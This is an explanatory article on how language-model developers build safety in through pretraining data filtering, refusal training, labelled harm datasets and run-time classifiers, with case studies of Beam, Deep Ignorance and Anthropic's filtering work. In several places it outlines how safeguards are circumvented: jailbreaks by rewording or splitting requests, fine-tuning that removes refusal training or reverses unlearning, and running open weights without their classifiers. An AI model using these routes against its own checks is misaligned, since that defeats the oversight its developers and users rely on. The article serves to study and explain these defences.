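# Safety training of large language models: data filtering, training on labelled conversations, and safety classifiers in use

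## How a language model is built and where safety work enters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by using the words so far to compute which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model that has been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The knowledge that lets it explain how a vaccine works can also let it help with harmful acts, such as making a weapon, breaking into a hospital's computers or abusing a child. Developers try to prevent that help at three points. They remove documents from the training data, train the model on conversations that people or other models have labelled as safe or unsafe, and run safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model is in use.

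### From raw text to a released model

Development starts with a corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the corpus for its model Beam, starting with 245 billion raw web pages. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. After more filtering, and with code and scientific material added, the corpus came to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At this stage the developer can still remove, rewrite or add documents, but finding the documents that need changing is hard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers struggle to curate web datasets because the datasets are so large.

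Then comes pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The training program takes a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one (Beam's vocabulary holds 151,936). The program compares this guess with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. Over a text of T tokens, the quantity to push down is

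L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a model that spread its bets evenly over Beam's vocabulary would score about 11.9, and one that always gave the true token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Nothing in the formula separates a paragraph about vaccines from a paragraph about poisons. To predict either one well, the weights have to store something of what it contains.

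Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens, with each text appearing 1.7 times on average, and took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training models of this general kind takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer who finds dangerous documents in the corpus after pretraining cannot simply delete them from the weights. Researchers have methods for "unlearning" particular knowledge, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that further training on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back.

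Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, still by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods include safety work. Some SFT examples show a refusal, and the RL judge gives lower scores to answers that provide harmful help.

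Safety examples and tasks can be a small part of a model's training. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam for safety and alignment and another for coding, reasoning and similar work, then had a final model learn from both. In the safety version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised fine-tuning data, and safety tasks had a weight of 5% in the reinforcement learning mixture.

A developer can still change how the model behaves during post-training, and each round can alter the effects of the previous one. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the Beam safety version's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Microsoft AI (2026) calls balancing refusal and compliance a key technical challenge in developing its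 MAI-Thinking-1 model, and also trains for safety and helpfulness within RL.

A finished model is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Safety classifiers belong to the system, so once the weights are settled for a given version, the developer can still add, retune or replace a classifier without changing them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the same techniques, rates altering a model through its pretraining data as requiring very high computing resources, and altering it through post-training as requiring moderate to high ones. It rates run-time controls as the easiest to modify.

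The last stage is release. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and retrain them.

### Not knowing, not saying, not letting through

People often confuse three results of safety work: the model lacks some information, the model refuses to provide it, or the system blocks it. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden its model to help with folding paper aeroplanes, and a user asks for a design that flies a long way.

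The developer can try to keep knowledge of paper aeroplanes out of the model by removing pages about them before pretraining. If the filter works, the model produces vague or wrong instructions however the user phrases the request. But pages about origami and gliders are still in the corpus, and a capable model may infer usable instructions for a paper aeroplane from them. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this kind of inference from harmless material. A user can also paste a folding guide into the conversation and ask for help following it. Filtering also withholds help from people with legitimate uses, such as a physics teacher who wants a paper aeroplane for a lesson.

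The developer can instead leave the pages in and train the model to decline. The folding steps are then still in the weights, but the model is less likely to produce them. This is more flexible, because the model can learn to help the teacher and refuse others. However, a jailbreak, which is an input designed to make the model break its rules, may still extract the steps by rewording the request, splitting it into small parts or putting it in a story.

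A developer can add a classifier without changing the model. The model would still write the folding instructions, but a separate program checks the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks it. A user can split the request into harmless-looking pieces here too, perhaps across several accounts, and the check works only where somebody runs it.

The Frontier Model Forum calls these three kinds of safety work capability limitation, behavioural alignment, and detection and intervention. Developers also control access, for instance by giving a verified teacher a version with fewer restrictions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups access control with monitoring as deployment measures.

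All of this can look the same to a user, who gets no help with the paper aeroplane in any of these cases. But a model that refuses all of a hundred requests may still contain detailed knowledge of the subject, and counting refusals can't show whether it does. To find out, a tester has to get past the refusals, for example by retraining a copy of the model until it stops refusing.

Developers added some of the three aims later. The filters of around 2021 mostly targeted toxic language, and the papers from 2021 and 2022 that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites already describe problems with cost, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. In early human-feedback training, people compared pairs of answers, and developers used RL to train the model towards the kind they preferred. Developers later handed much of the judging to AI systems working from written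 principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and built dedicated classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. As late as June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers relied more on safeguards after deployment than on limiting what models know. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed among its updates research showing that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into a model. So filtering is central to the field again, and it now targets dangerous knowledge.

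### Why open weights change the problem

After releasing a closed model, the developer can still patch it, tighten a classifier or, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, withdraw the model altogether. The developer loses this control when it releases the weights openly. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported the release of Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, an even larger model with 816 billion parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can now run either model where its developer cannot monitor it.

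When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safety measures that necessarily come with them are those built into the weights. If the developer also supplies a paper-aeroplane classifier, the person who downloads both can run the model without it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still recommend such add-ons because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, but do not expect them to stop anyone determined. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo the refusal training.

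Gaps in knowledge left by data filtering also remain in a model when its weights are released. They are harder to reverse than trained refusals, because whoever holds the weights has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, whereas a refusal only needs to be weakened. For this reason, Tse and colleagues count data filtering among the most durable defences available, but it is not permanent. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can at most hope to make harmful retraining burdensome. Thousands of open-weight variants with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

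It is less clear how much this matters for the very largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. That is fair for retraining, but as they acknowledge, one such actor can share a copy with the safety training removed, and others then need only the resources to run it.

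Reflection AI, for example, filtered Beam's corpus for duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but left tailored detection of individual harms to future models. The downloadable weights therefore seem to rely mainly on refusal training to prevent help with weapons or hacking. The company defends the release by rating Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

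Openness also has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model itself instead of probing it through an interface, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Developers can also open a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release allows time for testing, but publishing the weights is still irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

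### Recall and false-positive rate

Filters and classifiers miss some harmful items and wrongly flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items they catch, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items they flag. A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which to act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored pretraining documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Moving the threshold changed the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

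Suppose that 10,100 requests reach the paper-aeroplane classifier in a day, and that 100 of them really do ask for folding instructions. These numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Forbidden requests caught (of 100) | Recall | Harmless requests flagged (of 10,000) | False-positive rate | Harmless share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 70% | 10 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Middle | 90 | 90% | 100 | 1% | 52.6% |
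| Low | 98 | 98% | 500 | 5% | 83.6% |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the low one catches 28 more forbidden requests but blocks 490 more innocent ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do, and it clearly isn't worthwhile for requests about paper aeroplanes.

At the middle threshold, the classifier flags only 1% of harmless requests, but more than half of the requests it flags are harmless because harmless requests outnumber forbidden ones a hundred to one. In real traffic the imbalance may be much greater. If one request in 10,000 asked for folding instructions, the classifier, at the same threshold, would flag about 110 harmless requests for every forbidden one it caught.

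Recall and false-positive rate can also be calculated for a model's own refusals. In Reflection AI's conversational tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Treated as a classifier, it had a recall of 88.9% and a false-positive rate of 18.5%. These rates are for a set of test prompts, and may be quite different in everyday use.

To calculate either number, someone must first decide which items are truly harmful. This is easy for paper aeroplanes, but two careful people may well disagree about a question on how a virus spreads or how malware hides itself. Any recall figure for such questions therefore depends on whose judgement the tester used.

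## Harm categories and the labelling of safe and unsafe conversations

Developers write harm policies to limit disagreement over which conversations are unsafe. A harm policy sets out what a developer's model may and may not help with, and divides the forbidden help into categories such as fraud or self-harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, presents the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. People and models then label conversations safe or unsafe under the policy. Developers use these labels to train and test models and safety classifiers, so an error in the policy can affect both the training and the tests.

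### What counts as harmful

AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories. Its technical paper, *AILuminate* (2025), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences could be. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) separates the terms in much the same way. Labels identify hazards, so a guide to forging cheques counts as hazardous even if nobody follows it.

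Most of the benchmark's definitions distinguish information from assistance. An answer may describe a violent crime, as a history of bank robbery does, but it is unacceptable if it enables, encourages or endorses one, as a plan for robbing a bank would. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter, because even describing the abuse of a child makes an answer unacceptable.

"Harmful" overlaps with "offensive", "illegal" and "sensitive", but differs from them in meaning. Offensive content insults or upsets people. The AILuminate rules allow a model to demean people for their profession or politics, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. A social network may be stricter about manners. Bluesky's moderation labels, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examines, include one for rude posts.

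Laws differ between countries, and content can be unsafe without being illegal. An answer that encourages disordered eating fails the AILuminate standard, although an eating disorder is not a crime. A sensitive subject needs care, whatever the purpose of the question. For example, a parent who asks how to recognise grooming is raising a very sensitive subject to protect a child, and Reflection AI included such questions in its child-safety tests. OpenAI likewise encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, but wants its models never to give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

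A policy can also depend on where the material came from. According to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules let a model transform restricted material that a user supplies, such as hazardous information, but forbid this for sexual content involving minors.

### Three category lists

Reflection AI tests Beam in 15 harm categories. The Qwen team at Alibaba wrote a shorter list for its safety classifier, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets out. The three lists agree on the broad subjects and divide them quite differently:

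| Subject | Reflection AI (15 categories) | *AILuminate* (12) | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Three categories: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | One category, which also covers high-yield explosives | Part of "Violent", with all other weapons |
| Hacking | Its own category | An example under nonviolent crimes | An example under non-violent illegal acts |
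| Children | A category for non-sexual harm, and a separate policy on sexual abuse | Child sexual exploitation | No category of its own |
| Hate speech | With harassment | Its own category | Part of "Unethical Acts", with offensive language |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | No category | Unacceptable without a disclaimer | No category |
| Politics | No category | Election advice needs a disclaimer | "Politically Sensitive Topics" |
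| Jailbreaks | A style of request within the categories | A separate benchmark | Its own category, for requests only |

These choices affect what a test can measure. If a model handles biology well and chemistry badly, Reflection AI's list gives separate scores for each, whereas a single "Violent" score would hide the difference. Category names can also mislead. The Qwen team's "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information that could deceive the public or cause social harm. An annotator who read only the name would flag far too much, because it sounds like a ban on discussing politics. "Unethical Acts" is vague even with its definition, which includes "any immoral or unethical content".

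Developers borrow from one another's lists of harm categories. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the 13 categories of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which are based on the MLCommons list. Some lists are much more detailed. *Opir* (2026), a paper on a family of safety classifiers, has a list of 996 labels at three levels. The list includes a "safe and benign" category for material such as defensive cybersecurity and general medical information, which gives a classifier examples of sensitive subjects it should not flag.

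### Beam's four levels

A category identifies the subject of a request but not how bad it is. For that, Reflection AI gives each user turn one of four levels, C1 to C4. The requests below are invented, and concern a mild dual-use subject, opening locks:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Clearly harmless | How do the pins in a door lock work? |
| C2 | Grey but permissible: plausibly legitimate, though the answer may need limited detail or safety advice | I've lost the key to my shed. Can I open the padlock without ruining it? |
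| C3 | Grey but harmful: unclear intent or a good-sounding reason, but harmful content | For a talk on home security, write a burglar's full plan for entering a house on my street unnoticed. |
| C4 | Clearly harmful | My neighbour is away. How do I get into her house and take her jewellery? |

The boundary between C2 and C3 is the hardest to draw. The person with the shed may be lying, and the speaker may really have a talk to give, so the labels depend on the content requested. A full burglary plan is useful to a burglar whatever the reason for asking, whereas general advice about a padlock adds little to what a locksmith's website offers. A stricter developer could reasonably put the padlock question in C3.

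Reflection AI groups the four levels into two for scoring. At C1 and C2, the model passes if it answers or asks for clarification. At C3 and C4, it passes if it refuses or "pivots", which means helping with a different goal, such as securing the speaker's own front door. Each category has 60 single-turn conversations, 15 at each level, and 40 longer ones averaging three turns. Because each turn has its own label, a conversation can begin at C1 and end at C4.

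The Qwen team uses three grades: safe, controversial and unsafe. To find the controversial cases, it trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, which made some stricter than others. It then had the models label data they had not trained on, and graded a case as controversial when the strict and lenient models disagreed. This grade therefore marks requests near a model's boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the requests that people would disagree about.

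### How labelled conversations are made

Many developers hire people through vendors. Reflection AI obtained its test conversations from three vendors: Handshake, Mercor and Nemesys Insights. People wrote all the conversations and labelled the level of each turn, and language models then checked the labels. About half of the conversations are adversarial, in which the user tries to get around the model's limits.

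For AILuminate, three suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official tests, with equal numbers in each category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for hazardous help, and others imitate one who knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a researcher. None imitate an expert attacker. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, so together they checked at most 750.

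Red-teaming adds conversations that a real model handled badly. Handshake spent 1,000 hours and Mercor 500 hours attacking versions of Beam across 13 categories. Reflection AI used failures from earlier rounds in later training. Red-teaming is a good way to find weaknesses, but only those the red-teamers thought to look for.

Models can write variants much faster than people can. The Qwen team paired unsafe requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as making a bomb and making a cake, so that its classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Its assistants rarely produced unsafe answers, so the team used base models, which have had no safety training, to write them. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on another classifier, describes having a model rewrite a harmless text so that it fits one harm category but not a neighbouring one. For example, a text about kidnapping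 is labelled "yes" for kidnapping and "no" for physical violence. The classifier then has to learn which category the text fits, because recognising that the text is harmful is not enough to get both labels right.

Subject experts help where ordinary annotators lack knowledge. Reflection AI developed its child-safety prompts with specialists. MLCommons had a Stanford psychiatry group evaluate answers about suicide and self-harm, because psychiatrists can spot unacceptable answers that an average annotator may miss.

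Experts are scarce, so many projects let models handle the easy cases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three commercial models voted on examples from nine datasets, and people decided the 12,327 still in dispute. *Shieldstral* describes a method that takes less work: deleting any public example whose label differs from a model's. This removes plain mistakes, which are common in public datasets, but it probably also removes hard cases that the human annotator labelled correctly and the model did not.

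### Public datasets and the people behind them

In 2022, Anthropic released conversations from its harmlessness and red-teaming work. BeaverTails, released in 2023, contains questions and model answers in 14 harm categories. WildGuardTrain (2024) has separate human labels for whether the request is unsafe, whether the answer is unsafe, and whether the model refused, because a safe refusal often follows an unsafe request. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1 to add harm categories to WildGuardTrain. Newer collections are far larger. *Shieldstral* counts 45.2 million text samples from open datasets, although one text can appear several times with different questions.

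The datasets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The Qwen team tested its largest classifier in a strict mode, which counts controversial requests as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. It measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. The strict mode scored higher on the Aegis dataset, with 91.4 against 76.0, but the loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat, with 82.8 against 68.9.

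Much less is public about the annotators' working conditions. *BabelSafe* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, reports that people who checked its labels were paid $12 an hour. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) says in a note on annotator safety that the project used trained experts instead of open crowdsourcing. Neither fact shows how long people spend reading disturbing material or what support they get. The exposure can be considerable. For DICES, a dataset built to study disagreement, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, many of which contained harmful content.

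### Measuring agreement

If two annotators label 90% of conversations the same way, that sounds reliable. But if nearly all the conversations are safe, they could reach 90% by labelling almost everything safe without reading it. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of label pairs on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels at random among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

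Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of conversations. If each labels half of all conversations unsafe, they would disagree on 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. If each labels only a tenth unsafe, they would disagree on 18% by chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and alpha falls to about 0.44. Both values leave out a small correction for sample size. By a common rule of thumb, researchers can rely on labels with an alpha of 0.8 or more and should distrust those below about 0.67.

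Reflection AI used alpha to check the language model that judges Beam's answers. Three people independently labelled the behaviour in each of 600 prompt-response pairs as answered, pivoted, refused, asking for clarification or incoherent. (The company mentions six labels but defines only these five.) Alpha among the three labellers was 0.6 on the full set of labels and rose to 0.8 once "refused" and "pivoted" were merged, so they often disagreed about which of those two applied. An answer that declines and then names a helpline, for example, could fit either label. Merging the two is reasonable because both behaviours get the same score at every level.

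The model judge agreed with the human majority on 91.5% of the 600 pairs, with an alpha of 0.8. When classifying refusals, the judge seems to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

However, this check covers what the model did, which is easier to decide than whether a request or an answer is harmful. *BabelSafe* gives an idea of how much harder it is to judge harm. Ten people judged each sampled item, with the relevant safety rule to refer to. Their individual judgements matched the dataset's model-written labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests but only 72.6% for answers. These are raw percentages across 13 language settings, so they aren't directly comparable with Reflection AI's.

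AILuminate uses a group of models to judge whether answers break the policy. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers labelled by a majority vote of three people, and tuned the group to miss as few violations as possible. As a result, the group wrongly flags many acceptable answers, and *AILuminate* names evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark's scores.

### Whether labels can stand in for harm

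Developers want to prevent harm, but they train and test on labels. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The policy forbids the kinds of help that lead to harm.
2. People who apply the policy carefully reach the same label.
3. The conversation contains enough information to choose that label.
4. The label stays correct while the model is in use.

If all four are true, a model that behaves as the labels require should cause less harm than one that does not.

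The link between violating a policy and causing harm is partly an assumption. MLCommons says it did not develop its categories to assess the risk of actual harm. Its overall grade weights every violation equally, so an answer that defames someone counts as much as one that helps make nerve gas. Separate grades for each category reduce this problem but don't remove it. For rare, severe harms such as chemical attacks, labels based on expert judgement may still be the best measure available, because nobody can wait for an attack to find out which answers were dangerous.

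The evidence against consistent labelling is stronger. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labelled BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset, but this assumes that people would disagree across the whole dataset as often as the models did in one category.

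Researchers looked for the causes of disagreement between annotators in DICES by fitting a simple set of rules to each person's labels. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the model answered safely. Others faced questions the policy didn't cover, such as whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful remark. Annotators also disagreed because their values differed. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the model kindly changed the subject, millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement as noise and can erase a minority's view.

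*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that culture matters even in general-purpose datasets, although it cites earlier work in which people's moral values predicted their labels better than broad demographic groups did. The AILuminate guidelines follow US cultural norms. MLCommons commissioned an Indian organisation to write Hindi prompts with local social workers and journalists because its main suppliers had only a lay understanding of the culture.

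Defenders of labelling can reply that much of this is repairable, since better annotator training corrects misunderstandings and clearer wording closes gaps in the policy. For value differences, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. The added rules can only make more content count as unsafe, so this would protect those groups but increase over-refusal. It would also leave out anyone who thinks the majority is already too strict. For weapons, the annotators' lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle than disagreement about values.

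Intent is harder to handle because a conversation may not show it. François and colleagues note that it is difficult to discern and may change over time. The usual response is to label the content instead, as Reflection AI does at C3. The AILuminate guidelines allow generic, widely known information unless the user shows malicious intent. They forbid dangerous help that goes beyond common knowledge, whatever the user seems to want, and this includes assembling public facts into a plan of action.

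This makes labels more consistent, but an honest specialist may get the same refusal as a criminal. It also fails to catch a harmful project that someone spreads over several conversations, each of which is correctly labelled safe.

Policies change over time and vary between products. *Shieldstral* points out that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform. One answer is a classifier that reads the policy each time it runs. The *Shieldstral* classifier takes a yes-or-no question in ordinary language and reached an F1 of 91.3 on categories designed separately from its training list, though a model wrote the test examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a similar tool for new or changing harms, where policies must adapt quickly and the classifier's response time matters less. A developer can then change the policy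 without relabelling any data, but an assistant trained on the old labels still needs further training.

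## Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can apply a harm policy to the pretraining data as well as to conversations, by removing or replacing documents before training. How well this works depends a lot on what the developer wants to keep out.

### Knowledge, behaviour and unlearning

Filtering for knowledge aims to leave a model ignorant of something, such as how to make a nerve agent. Filtering for behaviour aims to stop the model from picking up a way of acting. A developer might remove abusive forum posts so that the model does not write like the people who posted them, even though it will still know what an insult is. (Developers also remove child abuse images from datasets, but mainly because possessing them is illegal.)

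In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage. A model trained without them might be both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it.

In unlearning, the developer trains the model on all the data and then tries to remove particular knowledge from its weights. In Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), for example, further training pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, while holding them steady on other text. Circuit breaking, a related method, also disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces. Either method can make a model appear to lack the knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo the effect at negligible cost, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues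 (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

Several developers filter dangerous knowledge out of their pretraining data but say little about how. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions filtering out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed hacking-related data when training its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright. Most of the public evidence on filtering therefore comes from much smaller models that researchers trained to study it.

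### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

Biderman is one of the researchers behind the best-known of these experiments, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They worked with a stand-in for the dangerous material, the knowledge that a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio covers. Its questions concern dual-use biology and are harmless in themselves. The pipeline has three steps:

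1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A program then searched every document in the corpus for these terms. Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in without further review, which settled the matter for about nine documents in ten.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read what the blocklist had flagged and estimated how likely each document was to contain the target knowledge. The pipeline removed documents above a threshold and released the rest. This step is there because a word such as "pathogen" also turns up in perfectly ordinary biology.
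3. **Replacement.** Removing documents leaves the corpus short of text, and short of science in particular. The researchers filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and a corpus of more than 400 million documents. Searching for words takes very little computation, and the classifier had to process only a small part of the corpus, so filtering used about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

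An example with invented numbers shows how the two filters interact. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. The blocklist flags 99% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier then removes 95% of the hazardous documents that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
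| Flagged by the blocklist | 9,900 | 7,999,200 |
| Then removed by the classifier | 9,405 | 159,984 |
| On the wrong side at the end | 595 kept | 159,984 removed |

The 595 hazardous documents left in the corpus are the 100 that the blocklist missed and the 495 that the classifier wrongly released. About 94% of the removed documents are harmless, but they make up only 0.16% of the harmless text. Using the blocklist alone would leave only 100 hazardous documents, but it would remove nearly eight million harmless ones. The extra 495 probably don't matter if they all repeat the same vague news story, but a single good laboratory manual among them might.

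O'Brien and colleagues tested two filters. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The "weak filter" was identical for the main part of pretraining but added the classifier in a short final stage on more specialised text, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier therefore played a smaller part in the finished models than the pipeline's design suggests. The researchers chose to over-filter because they worried more about missing hazardous documents than about losing harmless ones.

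### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in performance should come from the filtering. The model trained on unfiltered data answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter.

A model can score 46% on that test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability after the question. On this second version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit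 breaking lowered scores a little further.

Filtering did little harm to the models' other knowledge. EleutherAI reports slight losses on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with the strong filter and no notable losses with the weak one. This surprised the team because the blocklist had removed so much harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subject, drawn from the same body of work as the exam questions. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid the circuit breaking, but it didn't teach the filtered models any more of the target biology.

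Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had a model write a question about each. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt, because it could still read and reason about the text. Circuit breaking helped here, since it disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then also gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

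The researchers also tried to go beyond keeping models ignorant by training them on documents full of false biology. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a similar experiment in the same month, covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They compared six ways to spot hazardous documents. The method that needed the least compute matched names from a list, and one of the most compute-intensive used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written policy.

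Chen and colleagues tested these methods on model-written examples because they lacked labelled documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 96 out of 100, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier reached 94. Running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team had the small classifier scan everything and Claude check what it flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. The team suggests that real web documents differ from the model-written ones in the test, which is a good reason to distrust any filter tested only on synthetic text.

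With the best filter, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. This is the "33% relative" reduction in the published summary. The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model was not far above guessing to begin with, and the result says little about a model that really knows the subject. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their harmless tests at this setting. More aggressive settings mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. They left open how easily fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

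### Filtering single tokens

Both teams removed whole documents, which discards harmless text when only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term. The developer can leave the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. Using a placeholder works better.

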